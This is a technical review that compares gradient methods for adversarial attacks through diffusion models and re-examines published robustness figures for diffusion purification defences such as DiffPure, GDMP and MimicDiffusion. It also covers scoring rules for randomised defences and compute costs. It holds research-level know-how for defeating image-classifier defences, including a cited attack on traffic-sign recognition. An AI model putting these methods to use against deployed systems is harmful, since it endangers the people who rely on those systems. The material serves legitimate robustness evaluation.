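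Researchers who attack classifiers directly often distort the substitute's gradient on purpose so that the attack transfers better. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), a review, describes several such methods. The Skip Gradient Method, which is unrelated to ACA's skip gradient, gives more weight to the gradient that passes through a network's skip connections. Backward Propagation Attack replaces the derivative of the ReLU activation with that of a smoother function. Another method ignores the attention branch of a transformer during the backward pass.

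### Comparisons where the shortcut wins

*You Only Look One Step* reports the opposite ranking. Its method, SDO, runs the full sampler but keeps the network's Jacobian only at the first step, which receives the noise latent. The experiment used 1,179 generated ImageNet pictures that ResNet-50 classified correctly. SDO then searched near each picture's starting noise for a version that ResNet-50 mislabelled, using a 30-step sampler and 30 updates.

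| Method | Success (%) | FID | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDO | 96.32 | 58.2 | 0.023 |
| DOODL | 51.61 | 70.4 | 0.084 |
| AdjointDPM | 52.54 | 85.3 | 0.098 |

SDO is nearly a skip gradient. When the input is close to pure noise, an ideal network's noise prediction is almost a copy of it, so the first step's Jacobian is close to a multiple of the identity. In the two-dimensional example, this Jacobian scales both directions equally to within about 0.1%. The table is therefore close to a direct comparison between ignoring the chain and differentiating all of it, and ignoring it does better by 44 points.

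However, the comparison is unfair. Neither row shows the exact gradient of ordinary DDIM, because AdjointDPM approximates the gradient and DOODL differentiates a reversible sampler. The updates were also plain gradient descent, with a fixed learning rate of 0.1 and each coordinate clipped to ±0.1. They neither normalized the gradient nor took its sign, so a large gradient could push a coordinate to its limit in one step. The two full-chain methods changed the images about four times as much as SDO but fooled the classifier half as often, which is consistent with overshooting. A sign step might close much of the gap. AdjointDPM's own paper reported a similar rate of about 51%, so that baseline doesn't look mishandled.

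*IDATA*'s ablation comes closer to changing only how the gradient is computed. Replacing ordinary backpropagation with reconstruction through an invertible sampler changed average transfer from 67.1% to 67.3% and LPIPS from 0.162 to 0.159. These results confirm that the memory-saving method does no harm, but they don't measure how much attack strength is lost with an approximate gradient, because both gradients are exact for their own samplers.

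The skip gradient is still in use. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) uses it to reduce computation when optimizing both the noise latent and a second set of variables. No attack paper published since 2025 appears to compare the skip gradient with the exact gradient through the same sampler.

### The missing experiment

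An experiment would settle the matter if it ran APA with both gradients at several lengths, say 5, 10, 20 and 50 steps, on the same images with the same LoRA weights. It would need two series of runs, because length and starting noise are separate variables. One series would always start from pure noise and vary the number of steps. The other would keep the 50-step spacing and vary the starting noise level. Guidance and augmentation would have to be off, or act at the same noise levels in every run.

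If the exact gradient leads by about 12 points at every sampler length, Jiang and colleagues are right that APA-GC does better because its gradient is more precise. If the two versions perform about equally when both use ten steps, most of the advantage came from the shorter sampler. If the lead shrinks or reverses at 50 steps, that would suggest ill-conditioning, which measuring the loss at several distances along each update would test directly.

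The limit on the latent should be tight enough to keep white-box success well below 100%. Recording the substitute's loss after every iteration would show which gradient makes faster progress. Comparisons of transfer rates should hold LPIPS and FID equal, since a latent limit of 0.4 allows different amounts of visible change at different noise levels. The random-sign control suggested earlier for ACA would also be useful here.

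## What happened when purification defences were re-tested with exact gradients?

Purification defences give better evidence about gradient quality than image-generating attacks do, because several groups have attacked the same defence on the same dataset with the same limit on pixel changes. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8/255, DiffPure's robust accuracy was about 70% when the attack used the adjoint method. In later tests with better gradients, it was about 46%, or 17% under a harsher scoring rule. The gradient explains most of the first drop, but the choice of attack and the scoring rule can each change the result by more than 15 percentage points.

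### From 70% to 46%

When Nie and colleagues tested DiffPure using AutoAttack with adjoint gradients, robust accuracy was 70.64% with WideResNet-28-10, a common CIFAR-10 classifier, and 71.29% with the larger WideResNet-70-16. The table compares these results with later tests on the smaller classifier that scored each attacked image on a single purification. One row comes from *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* by Yiming Liu and colleagues (2024), a different group from the one that developed DiffProtect.

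| Test | Gradient | Attack | Images | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | Adjoint | AutoAttack | 512 | 70.64 |
| Lee and Kim | Adjoint | PGD, 200 iterations | 512 | 74.38 |
| Lee and Kim | 20-step surrogate | AutoAttack, 100 iterations | 512 | 63.60 |
| Lee and Kim | 20-step surrogate | PGD, 200 iterations | 512 | 46.84 |
| Kang and colleagues | Adjoint in the released code | AutoAttack with an extra loss, 100 iterations | 512 | 46.88 |
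| Yiming Liu and colleagues | Checkpointing | AutoAttack | – | 62.11 |
| Kassis and colleagues | Checkpointing | AutoAttack, 10 iterations | 256 | 48.05 |
| Du and colleagues | Checkpointing | PGD with adaptive steps, 100 iterations | 510 | 45.69 |

Lee and Kim's two PGD rows differ only in the gradient, and replacing the adjoint lowered accuracy by 27.5 points. They attribute the lower accuracy to direct backpropagation, but they backpropagated through their surrogate, so the gradient was not exact. They did use an exact gradient on the deterministic ten-step purifier. With the same attack and step size, this lowered robust accuracy from 70.5% with the adjoint to 36.0%.

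The choice of attack also mattered. With the same surrogate, accuracy was almost 17 points higher under AutoAttack than under PGD. A likely reason is that AutoAttack can accept an image after one misclassification, which may be luck when the defence is random. Du and colleagues plotted the loss during an attack on one image, and it was much lower at the first misclassification than later in the run. Kang and colleagues kept optimizing images after the classifier had mislabelled them, for the same reason.

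Yiming Liu and colleagues obtained 62.11%, and Kassis and colleagues take the 14-point gap between that result and their own as confirmation that the earlier gradient code was faulty. It may well have been, but Lee and Kim's results show that a gap this large can also come from how an attack handles randomness.

The remaining results agree closely. With 256 to 512 images, sampling error is 2 to 3 points, so results of 45.69%, 46.84% and 48.05% can't be ranked. Kassis and colleagues list Lee and Kim's result as 48.28%, which is the mean plus one standard deviation. Their own result therefore appears to beat the surrogate by a fraction of a point, but it is slightly worse when compared with the mean. *ADBM* (2024), which also used checkpointing with many attack iterations, reports 45.83% for DiffPure with a random 100-step sampler and 41.21% with DDIM.

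Kang and colleagues' figure deserves more caution. They report testing 512 images, but all nine of their results against DiffPure are whole multiples of 1/64 (46.88% is 30/64), which would rarely happen with 512 images. If they actually used 64 images, the sampling error is about 6 percentage points.

On ImageNet, with a perturbation limit of 4/255 and ResNet-50 as the classifier, DiffPure's accuracy under attack was 40.9% with the adjoint and 38.7% with Lee and Kim's surrogate, which was limited to ten network calls by memory. With Du and colleagues' exact gradient, accuracy fell to 24%. They tested only 100 images but ran 50 attack iterations, compared with Lee and Kim's 20, so the surrogate's coarseness may not be the only reason for the gap.

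### Rankings that changed

DiffPure had ranked ahead of adversarially trained classifiers in the adjoint result. But its robust accuracy of about 46% is well below that of the best such classifier of the same size in Lee and Kim's comparison, which kept 66.0% accuracy under PGD and 63.4% under AutoAttack.

Lee and Kim found that purification and adversarial training work worse together, contrary to what Nie and colleagues had reported. One adversarially trained classifier kept 69.0% accuracy alone, 58.2% behind a purifier with moderate noise, and 53.0% with twice as many noising steps. The purifier in this test and the attacker's copy of it both took only five denoising steps, so the attacker could compute the gradient without a shortened surrogate.

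GDMP, the defence that guides each denoising step towards the input, lost even more accuracy. On WideResNet-28-10, its accuracy was 90.06% against an attack that ignored the purifier, 75.59% against BPDA and 24.06% against Lee and Kim's surrogate attack. Kassis and colleagues reduced the accuracy to 19.53% by including the gradient paths through the guidance.

The better gradient also changed the verdict on guidance itself:

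| Guidance in GDMP | Accuracy under BPDA (%) | Accuracy under the surrogate attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.23 | 38.44 |
| Mean squared error | 75.59 | 24.06 |
| Structural similarity | 74.02 | 6.88 |

Under BPDA, the three versions look equally robust. With the surrogate's gradient, the guided versions are much less robust, and the version with the highest accuracy on clean images (93.75%) is the least robust. This makes sense because guidance pulls the output back towards the attacked image and can restore part of the perturbation.

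A similar reversal occurred for SODEF, a defence that uses a differential equation but no diffusion model. The undefended classifier kept 53.69% accuracy. Adding SODEF appeared to raise this to 57.76% when Lee and Kim attacked with the adjoint, but an attack with the exact gradient reduced it to 49.28%, which means the defence had made the classifier easier to attack.

### Noisy copies and attack iterations

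With $P(x,\omega)$ for the purified image when the run's noise is $\omega$, the EOT gradient over $N$ runs is

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\nabla_x\,\ell\big(f(P(x,\omega_n)),y\big).$$

The random error in this average shrinks as $1/\sqrt N$. For PGD, only the sign of each pixel's gradient matters. If a pixel's gradient has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$ over runs, the average has the right sign with probability about $\Phi(\sqrt N\,|\mu|/s)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For a pixel with $|\mu|/s=0.1$, this probability is 62% with 10 copies, 67% with 20 and 87% with 128.

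Extra iterations can partly replace extra copies. The attacker draws new noise at every iteration, so errors in successive steps tend to cancel as long as the true gradient changes slowly. Lee and Kim used 20 copies for 200 iterations, or 4,000 gradients per image, while Kassis and colleagues used 128 copies for ten iterations, or 1,280 gradients. The two studies' single-purification results for DiffPure differ by about one point.

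Long attacks may not be necessary. In Du and colleagues' example, the loss levelled off after about 20 iterations, and *DiffHammer* (2024) reports effective attacks within 10 to 30. The effect of the number of copies is harder to assess because Kassis and colleagues also changed the scoring rule when they compared 10 copies with 128. They report negligible gains beyond 128.

Averaging 128 BPDA gradients with EOT reduces the noise in the estimate but doesn't correct its bias, because every BPDA gradient leaves out the purifier's derivative.

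### Scoring a random defence

Suppose a finished adversarial image has probability $p$ of fooling the classifier on any one purification. If the tester purifies the image once, the defence succeeds with probability $1-p$. If the tester purifies it $N$ times and counts the defence as failing when any purification fails, the probability of success is $(1-p)^N$. Under a majority vote, the defence succeeds if fewer than half of the $N$ purifications fail. The table gives the probability of success under each rule.

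| Failure rate $p$ | One purification (%) | Worst of ten (%) | Majority of ten (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 95 | 60 | over 99 |
| 0.30 | 70 | 3 | 85 |
| 0.60 | 40 | under 1 | 17 |

A fourth rule averages the classifier's scores over many purifications and takes the label with the highest average. Du and colleagues use this rule and call it the expected prediction. It usually agrees with the majority vote, but a few very confident runs can outweigh a larger number of uncertain ones.

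*DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) argues for the worst-of-$N$ rule because an attacker can submit the same image repeatedly, so one purification understates the risk. It usually sets $N=10$, assuming that a system such as a login check will block the attacker after ten attempts. Kassis and colleagues add that a spam or phishing filter may never block anyone, in which case even a small failure rate eventually lets the image through. They propose the majority vote as a remedy.

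Part of this dispute is about which defence to test. One purification and worst-of-ten both evaluate a system that classifies a single purified copy, but they differ in how many attempts the attacker gets. Majority voting and the expected prediction evaluate a system that purifies every input many times. A developer who deploys a single purification cannot claim the majority-vote accuracy. The extra computation needed for repeated purification may be acceptable, though. On an A100, Kassis and colleagues purified one copy of a CIFAR-10 image in 5.29 seconds, ten copies in 6.54 seconds and 128 copies in 26.53 seconds.

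Kassis and colleagues measure clean accuracy on one purification and robust accuracy on the worst of ten, so the difference between the two includes failures that would have happened without an attack. An unperturbed image that is misclassified after 5% of purifications would fail the worst-of-ten test about 40% of the time.

The other weakness is that the rule applies at every attack iteration, and the attack stops at the first failure. A run of 100 iterations therefore gives the attacker up to 1,000 purifications. An image that fails one purification in 500 would fail at least once in such a run about 86% of the time, yet the deployed defence would draw new noise and probably classify it correctly. Purifying the finished image again with fresh noise would measure the resubmission risk more directly. Yiming Liu and colleagues do this 20 times and count the image as a failure if any purification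 fails. Their own attack left DiffPure at 56.25% under this rule, and Kassis and colleagues' attack left it at 30.86%.

### BPDA against the exact gradient

Kassis and colleagues' main experiment is the cleanest comparison between BPDA and an exact gradient on these defences. They ran AutoAttack on 256 CIFAR-10 images with a WideResNet-70-16 classifier, allowing up to 100 iterations and using ten purifications for both EOT and scoring.

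| Defence and gradient | Worst of ten (%) | Majority of ten (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure, BPDA | 32.81 | 72.27 |
| DiffPure, exact | 17.19 | 39.45 |
| GDMP, BPDA | 27.73 | 53.52 |
| GDMP, exact | 7.03 | 16.80 |

Switching to exact gradients made the attack on DiffPure succeed on 40 more images under the worst-of-ten rule and 84 more under the majority vote. Both differences are far too large to be due to chance. The difference is smaller under worst-of-ten partly because that rule gives even a weak attack many chances to succeed by luck.

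The scoring rule affects DiffPure's measured accuracy about as much as the gradient does. Accuracy under BPDA falls by 39 points when the rule changes from majority vote to worst-of-ten, and by 33 points when exact gradients replace BPDA under majority vote. Changing both lowers accuracy from 72% to 17%, and researchers who changed them together could wrongly attribute the whole drop to better gradients.

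Calling a gradient "full" also doesn't guarantee that it is accurate. DiffHammer's paper had reported 36.91% worst-of-ten accuracy for a "full" gradient attack on DiffPure, making the attack weaker than the BPDA attack above. Kassis and colleagues attribute this to mismatched forward and backward steps in DiffHammer's code. The two experiments also used different attacks and test images, so the code may not explain the whole gap.

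The surrogate process comes much closer to the exact gradient than BPDA does. In the same majority-vote setting, it left DiffPure at 43.75%, 4.3 points above the exact gradient. That difference is 11 images out of 256, which makes an advantage for exact gradients plausible but is too small to establish it, although Kassis and colleagues say the result proves it "unequivocally".

Increasing the number of purifications from ten to 128 raised DiffPure's majority-vote accuracy from 39.45% to 47.72% and GDMP's from 16.80% to 32.81%, even though the attacker also averaged gradients over 128 copies. A larger vote helps with images that are misclassified less than half the time. DiffPure's worst-case accuracy barely changed, from 17.19% to 17.58%, so images that are classified correctly in all ten purifications at every iteration seem to be misclassified very rarely.

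MimicDiffusion shows the largest change. The original paper reported robust accuracies of 92.67% with WideResNet-28-10 and 92.26% with WideResNet-70-16. When Kassis and colleagues included the gradient paths through the guidance, accuracy fell to 2.73% and 4.30%. These figures count an input as a failure if any of its 128 purifications fails, which is much stricter than the original rule. The majority-vote results are a fairer comparison, and they are still about 65 points below the original figures, at 25.78% and 27.73%.

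### Du and colleagues' replication

To score an attack, Du and colleagues' MEFA framework saves the final adversarial images and purifies them again, either once or 50 times, without repeating the attack. This removes the advantage an attack gets from stopping when purification happens to fail. They used 510 CIFAR-10 images with WideResNet-28-10 and 20 noisy copies per gradient. They also ran the released DiffAttack code (Kang) and scored its results the same way.

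| Attack on DiffPure | One purification (%) | Expected prediction, 50 purifications (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BPDA | 80.39 | 86.08 |
| DiffAttack (Kang) | 55.49 | 61.57 |
| Surrogate process | 50.39 | 50.59 |
| Exact gradient | 45.69 | 42.75 |

The exact gradient beats DiffAttack (Kang) by 9.8 points when each image is purified once and by 18.8 points when results are averaged over 50 purifications. Averaging helps the defence against DiffAttack but slightly hurts it against the exact gradient. This fits the simple model above, in which averaging moves every image towards its more common outcome. A weak attack leaves many images that fail only occasionally, which averaging corrects, while a strong attack leaves many that fail most of the time, which averaging makes fail more consistently.

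The rerun result of 55.49% is also well above the 46.88% that Kang and colleagues published for the same attack. Du and colleagues attribute this to scoring during the attack. If the original test used 64 images, chance could explain some of the difference.

Scores from a single purification are noisy. In a smaller experiment, accuracy across three trials on the same 60 images ranged from 48.3% to 58.3% with one purification and from 55.0% to 58.3% with 50. With 510 images, this noise would be about a third as large, so it cannot explain a gap of nearly ten points.

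The adjoint method produced the weakest attack. When Du and colleagues re-scored its images, DiffPure kept 88.3% accuracy with one purification and 91.7% with 50, close to its accuracy without an attack. They list the sample as 100 images, although the percentages fit 60. The adjoint method also took longer, at 23 minutes per image compared with 18 for the exact gradient and about four for the surrogate.

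Their test of the energy-based defence shows that an exact gradient can be useless. With $U$ for the learned energy function, the Jacobian of each of the defence's 1,500 steps is

$$I-\frac{\eta^2}{2}\,\nabla^2 U(x),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. The original network used leaky ReLU activations, which consist of two straight pieces. Its second derivatives are therefore zero almost everywhere, and the exact Jacobian is the identity, the same as BPDA's. The true purifier still bends the image's path whenever an activation crosses from one piece to the other, but the derivative contains no information about this.

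Du and colleagues retrained the network with a smooth activation. The exact gradient reduced the retrained defence's accuracy to 6.08%, compared with 49.80% under BPDA. The original defence kept about 53.5% accuracy under BPDA, though an attacker might lower that further by using gradients from the smooth version.

### Special attack losses

Kang and colleagues designed their extra loss for long chains, where the classifier's gradient may vanish or explode before it reaches the input. The attack maximizes

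$$\ell_{\text{cls}}+\lambda\,\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{t\in S} d(x_t,x'_t),$$

where $x_t$ is the noised image at step $t$, $x'_t$ is the state at the same noise level during denoising, $d$ is a distance and $S$ is a set of sampled steps. They set $\lambda$ to 1. The extra terms reach the input through shorter chains than the classifier's loss does. Spreading them evenly over the schedule worked better than placing them only at its start or end.

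The theoretical argument for the loss is weak because it relies on an upper bound too large to restrict the quantity it bounds. That quantity is the total variation distance between the noised and denoised distributions, which can never exceed 1. The bound contains a constant that grows with the largest length of the score. For a CIFAR-10 image at DiffPure's noise level, a typical score has a length of about 170, which puts the bound at about 80 or more over the full denoising run.

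DiffHammer addresses a different problem, the averaging of gradients over all purifications. Wang and colleagues argue that this creates a "gradient dilemma" because the average may be a poor direction for attacking the purifications that can be defeated, so their attack concentrates on those.

Kassis and colleagues reimplemented both attacks with exact gradients and compared them with plain AutoAttack in the same CIFAR-10 setting as before:

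| Attack with exact gradients | DiffPure, worst of ten (%) | DiffPure, majority (%) | GDMP, worst of ten (%) | GDMP, majority (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 17.19 | 39.45 | 7.03 | 16.80 |
| DiffAttack (Kang) | 15.63 | 39.45 | 3.91 | 14.45 |
| DiffHammer | 10.16 | 38.28 | 7.81 | 25.39 |

The paper concludes that the specialised attacks offer no advantage, and the evidence supports this for DiffAttack (Kang). Under the majority vote, DiffAttack tied with AutoAttack on DiffPure and beat it by six images on GDMP. On ImageNet, with the transformer DeiT-S as the classifier, DiffAttack was weaker, leaving DiffPure with 42.21% accuracy compared with 32.81% under AutoAttack.

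The extra loss may still have helped in the original experiments, where the code used the adjoint method against DiffPure. When the gradient through the long chain is poor, a second signal from intermediate states could help, but it would add little once the main gradient was exact.

How well DiffHammer performs depends on the scoring rule. Under worst-of-ten, it beat AutoAttack on DiffPure by 18 images, about 2.3 standard errors if the two runs were independent. Kassis and colleagues dismiss differences of this size as random variation, but DiffHammer's strategy gives a reason to expect an advantage under this rule. Concentrating on vulnerable purifications can help an attacker who needs only one failure, but not one who needs a majority. DiffHammer's poor majority-vote result on GDMP fits this explanation, although its lack of an advantage there under worst-of-ten does not.

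Kassis and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect no gain. They prove that averaging gradients over purifications estimates the gradient of the expected loss, and they interpret this as the attacker reshaping the diffusion model's output distribution. This explains why a plain gradient attack can work, but it does not rule out that a different loss could make faster progress over a limited number of large steps.

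### What applies to image-generating attacks

The skip gradient is the same approximation as BPDA, so the BPDA results are directly relevant to it. Against DiffPure, dropping the sampler's Jacobian weakened the attack by 33 points under the majority vote. In Jiang and colleagues' APA attack, however, white-box success was nearly the same with and without the Jacobian.

Much of this contrast probably comes from how tightly the attacker is constrained. With DiffPure, each pixel can move by at most 8/255, and the defender then adds noise with a standard deviation about five times as large, so a perturbation has to be precise to survive. An attacker who optimizes a noise latent has a looser limit, and no one adds noise to the latent afterwards, so a rough direction can be enough. Rough directions might work less well if the limit on the latent were tighter.

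Most of the dispute over scoring does not apply to attacks that generate images with a diffusion sampler. An ordinary classifier gives a finished adversarial image the same label every time, so one evaluation is enough. EOT is also unnecessary unless the attacker's sampler draws fresh noise on each run. Randomness matters again when researchers test the generated images against a purifier. ACA's success rate against DiffPure, for example, could change under a majority vote.

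The finding about special losses doesn't generalize easily either. Kassis and colleagues measured success on the same defended system whose gradients they used, while many image-generating attacks aim to fool unseen classifiers. A technique that doesn't improve success on the defended system may still improve transfer to unseen classifiers, as guidance and augmentation did in APA.

Kassis and colleagues' last attack comes closest to what an image generator does. It replaces the 8/255 limit with a maximum LPIPS distance of 0.05 from the original image. The attacker optimizes the pixels together with a chain of smoothing filters, which vary from pixel to pixel and spread each change to neighbouring pixels. With exact gradients, this reduced DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 2.73% with WideResNet-28-10 and 3.13% with WideResNet-70-16, even with a majority vote over 128 purifications. Smooth,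 coordinated changes survive purification much better than pixel noise. ACA's changes may be smooth in the same way, which would help explain why its images got past DiffPure so often.

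## How can run times and success rates be compared fairly?

Published run times for attacks through a diffusion sampler range from about ten seconds to two minutes per image. They come from different graphics cards, image sizes and settings, so they cannot show which gradient method is fastest. Counting calls to the denoising network gives a fairer comparison. By that count, an exact gradient through 10 steps takes less computation than a skip gradient through 50 steps. Success rates are harder to compare because the allowed change to the image also varies between papers.

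### Published times and memory

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Models for Imperceptible and Transferable Adversarial Attack*, report both time and memory for their latent attack, DiffAttack (Chen). They are a different group from the one that developed ACA. Their attack uses a 20-step DDIM schedule but runs it in reverse for only five steps, so the latent it perturbs is still mostly image. It updates this latent 30 times and sets no hard limit on the change. Instead, it minimizes a loss with three parts:

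$$10\,\mathcal L_{\text{attack}} + 10{,}000\,\mathcal L_{\text{transfer}} + 100\,\mathcal L_{\text{structure}}.$$

The first part is the negative of the classifier's loss. The second is the variance across the image of the diffusion model's attention to the true class's name. Reducing it draws the model's attention away from the object, which is meant to mislead other classifiers too. The third part keeps the image's layout close to the original by matching a different set of attention maps. Five steps are few enough for ordinary backpropagation, and the paper mentions neither checkpointing nor an approximate gradient.

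The first table covers attacks that use a diffusion model. The DiffProtect figures come from *DUNE* (2026), which presents a method for protecting portraits against face swapping. The step and iteration counts in that row are DiffProtect's own published settings.

| Attack | GPU | Sampler steps per iteration | Attack iterations | Time per image (s) | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACA | A100 | 50 | 10 | 125.33 | – |
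| SCA | A100 | 10–20 | 10 | 9.85 | – |
| DiffAttack (Chen) | RTX 3090 | 5 | 30 | 29.9 | 14,083 MB |
| DiffProtect | RTX 3090 | 5 | 50 | 38.47 | 14,458 MiB |
| TAIGen | V100 | 100, with the attack acting at 20 | one run | 12 | – |

ACA's total consists of 60 seconds to map the photograph to a latent and 65.33 seconds to attack it. The ACA and DiffAttack (Chen) papers also timed older attacks that don't use a diffusion model:

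| Rival attack | What it changes | ACA paper, A100 (s) | DiffAttack (Chen) paper, RTX 3090 (s) | Memory on RTX 3090 (MB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADef | shape | 0.41 | – | – |
| ReColorAdv | colour | 3.86 | – | – |
| tAdv | texture | 4.88 | – | – |
| ACE | colour | 6.64 | – | – |
| SAE | colour | 8.80 | – | – |
| ColorFool | colour | 12.18 | – | – |
| cAdv | colour | 18.67 | – | – |
| NCF | colour | 10.45 | 18.6 | 374 |
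| MI-FGSM | pixels | – | 0.2 | 302 |
| DI-FGSM | pixels | – | 0.2 | 336 |
| TI-FGSM | pixels | – | 0.2 | 301 |
| PI-FGSM | pixels | – | 0.6 | 412 |
| S²I-FGSM | pixels | – | 5.5 | 305 |
| PerC-AL | pixels | – | 44.8 | 197 |
| BIA | pixels, with a trained generator | – | 0.01 | 242 |

DiffAttack (Chen) uses at least 34 times as much memory as any other method in its paper's comparison, but PerC-AL, which runs 1,000 iterations on pixels, takes 1.5 times as long.

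### Why the seconds cannot be ranked

NCF is the only attack that both papers timed, and it took 1.8 times as long on the RTX 3090 as on the A100. In the published figures, ACA took 4.2 times as long as DiffAttack (Chen). If the NCF ratio also held for these two attacks, correcting for the difference in hardware would raise the 4.2 to about 7.5.

A later test on shared hardware suggests this correction is too large. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* reports times for several attacks on an L40 and on an RTX Pro 6000. The attack it introduces was 1.7 to 1.8 times as fast as DiffAttack (Chen) and 4.5 to 11.1 times as fast as four other attacks, including ACA, APA and NatADiff. Each of those four therefore took about 2.5 to 6.5 times as long as DiffAttack (Chen). The uncorrected ratio of 4.2 falls within this range, but the corrected one doesn't.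 The two NCF timings used different substitute classifiers, so their ratio depends on more than the speed of the cards.

The same attack can differ widely in run time and memory use, even on the same GPU model. MI-FGSM took 0.2 seconds and used 302 MB in the DiffAttack (Chen) comparison, but took 1.05 seconds and used 2,544 MiB in *DUNE*, where the task was protecting faces. The recognition models, image sizes and numbers of iterations can all affect these figures.

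Batch size also affects measured speed and memory use. Larger batches use more of a graphics card's capacity, so they raise both the number of images processed per second and the peak memory. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (2025) compares pixel attacks on both measures, but one attack processed a single image at a time, another 16, and the rest 32 or 64. The single-image attack appears slow and light on memory partly because of its batch size. *Latent Transfer Attack* uses a cleaner procedure, timing every attack on 100 images with a batch size of one and reporting the standard deviation along with the mean.

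Papers also include different steps in their run times. The 2026 test on shared cards includes ACA's mapping stage and APA's fine-tuning but excludes the time to load the models. BIA's 0.01 seconds excludes the training of its generator, which can be the larger part of the total time. AMT-GAN, a makeup-based method in *DUNE*'s table, takes 0.2 seconds per image after 15.93 hours of training. Spread over 1,000 images, the training adds 57 seconds to each. ACA's mapping and APA's fine-tuning have to run again for every photograph, so a larger test set does not reduce the time they add per image.

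Finally, when two papers report the same number, both may be relying on a single measurement. The run times in *SCA*'s comparison table for ACA and seven older attacks match those in the ACA paper to two decimal places. The success rates that Jiang and colleagues and Pan and colleagues list for ACA also match the original exactly. Reusing published results is normal practice, but a mistake or a lucky setting in one experiment can then affect comparisons for years.

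### Counting network calls

A count of network calls removes the hardware from the comparison. Let one forward call to the denoising network be the unit, and let a backward call cost $c$ units. As before, $c$ is about 1 for the derivatives an attack needs, or 2 if the software also computes those for the weights. One attack iteration through $T$ steps then costs

$$T \ \text{(skip gradient)}, \qquad (1+c)\,T \ \text{(ordinary backpropagation)}, \qquad (2+c)\,T \ \text{(checkpointing)}.$$

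| Gradient | Sampler steps | Units per iteration |
|---|---|---|
| Skip gradient | 50 | 50 |
| Checkpointing | 50 | 150–200 |
| Checkpointing | 10 | 30–40 |
| Ordinary backpropagation | 10 | 20–30 |
| Ordinary backpropagation | 5 | 10–15 |

At equal length, the exact gradient takes three to four times as much compute as the skip gradient. But the number of steps matters as much as the method. A checkpointed gradient through a sampler of up to 12 steps if $c=2$, or 16 if $c=1$, takes less compute than a 50-step skip gradient. So the skip gradient is only sure to take less compute when both methods use the same sampler.

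ACA and DiffAttack (Chen) both use classifier-free guidance, which predicts the noise twice per step, once with the prompt and once without. ACA's ten attack iterations and final run make 11 passes through 50 steps, or 1,100 units. DiffAttack (Chen) takes 600 to 900 units for 30 iterations. It makes fewer calls than ACA while doing three times as many updates, and it appears to use an exact gradient.

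The count agrees reasonably well with measured run times where both are available. For Diff-PGD with two denoising steps, the count predicts that keeping the sampler in the backward pass takes two to three times as long as dropping it, and the measured times differed by a factor of two.

Units are comparable only for the same network at the same resolution. DiffAttack (Chen) works on images of 224 by 224 pixels, which give a latent of 28 by 28 positions. Stable Diffusion's usual 512 by 512 pixels give a latent of 64 by 64, with about five times as many positions, and each call takes correspondingly longer. To compare attacks that use different generators, a tester has to measure the number of arithmetic operations instead of counting units.

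### What the count leaves out

A fuller formula for one image is

$$C = C_0 + g\,K\,a\,T,$$

where $K$ is the number of attack iterations, $a$ is the multiplier from the previous formula (1, $1+c$ or $2+c$), and $g$ is 2 with classifier-free guidance and 1 without it. $C_0$ covers everything that happens once per photograph.

$C_0$ can be as large as the attack's own compute. ACA's mapping stage makes 50 calls to run DDIM in reverse, and its 500 updates to the empty-prompt embedding take another 1,000 to 1,500 units. The mapping and attack stages should therefore take about the same time, which matches the published 60 and 65.33 seconds.

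APA replaces the tuning with LoRA fine-tuning, in which every update also needs a forward and a backward call. Comparing only the attack loops of ACA and APA leaves out the tuning in ACA and the fine-tuning in APA.

Step-by-step guidance can change how the methods rank by compute. In each of APA's last ten sampler steps, the attack differentiates the classifier's loss on the one-step estimate with respect to the current latent. In Jiang and colleagues' formula, that derivative passes through the denoising network, which adds a backward call per step. With $c=1$, an iteration of APA-SG (the skip-gradient version, 50 steps) rises from 50 to 60 units, and one of APA-GC (checkpointing, ten steps) rises from 30 to 40, or to 50 if the code recomputes the guidance when it rebuilds each step. With $c=2$, APA-SG takes 70 units and APA-GC takes 60, or 80 with recomputation, so APA-GC, the exact version,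 might need more compute than APA-SG.

The count also leaves out the image decoder and the classifier. ACA decodes one image per attack iteration, while APA decodes about 20, because its guidance and augmentation each use one decoded image per step for the last ten steps. The decoder works at full image resolution, so it can take up a large share of the run time when the sampler has few steps. Decoding adds about the same time to both versions of APA, which reduces the relative difference between their run times.

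Memory use needs its own column because it can't be inferred from the number of model calls. It depends more on the number of steps in the backward pass than on the length of the schedule. *IDATA* notes that attacks often perturb a latent only a tenth of the schedule from the clean end, so a "50-step" attack may backpropagate through only five steps.

### Differences that have nothing to do with the gradient

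Four versions of the latent attack show how many settings change at once:

| | ACA | APA-SG | APA-GC | DiffAttack (Chen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 1.5 with LoRA | 1.5 with LoRA | Stable Diffusion |
| Gradient | skip | skip | exact | exact |
| Steps per iteration | 50 | 50 | 10 | 5 |
| Limit on each latent coordinate | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | none |
| Update rule | momentum and sign | momentum and sign | momentum and sign | AdamW |
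| Additions | similarity penalty | step guidance, augmentation | step guidance, augmentation | attention losses |

APA's limit never has any effect because ten steps of 0.04 cannot move a coordinate beyond 0.4, but ACA's limit can stop a coordinate at the third iteration.

With ResNet-50 as the substitute, ACA's images fooled unseen classifiers 59.49% of the time and APA-GC's 88.02%. It would be easy to credit the exact gradient with the whole 28.5 points, but Jiang and colleagues' ablation allows a rough breakdown. Without guidance and augmentation, the skip-gradient version reached only 48.28%, which is worse than ACA. The gap therefore splits into three parts:

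$$88.02-59.49 \;=\; \underbrace{-11.21}_{\text{generator, limit, other settings}} \;+\; \underbrace{27.04}_{\text{guidance and augmentation}} \;+\; \underbrace{12.70}_{\text{gradient and step count}}.$$

The gradient and the shorter sampler together account for less than half of the gap. The order of the changes also matters, because guidance and augmentation might add a different amount when used with an exact gradient.

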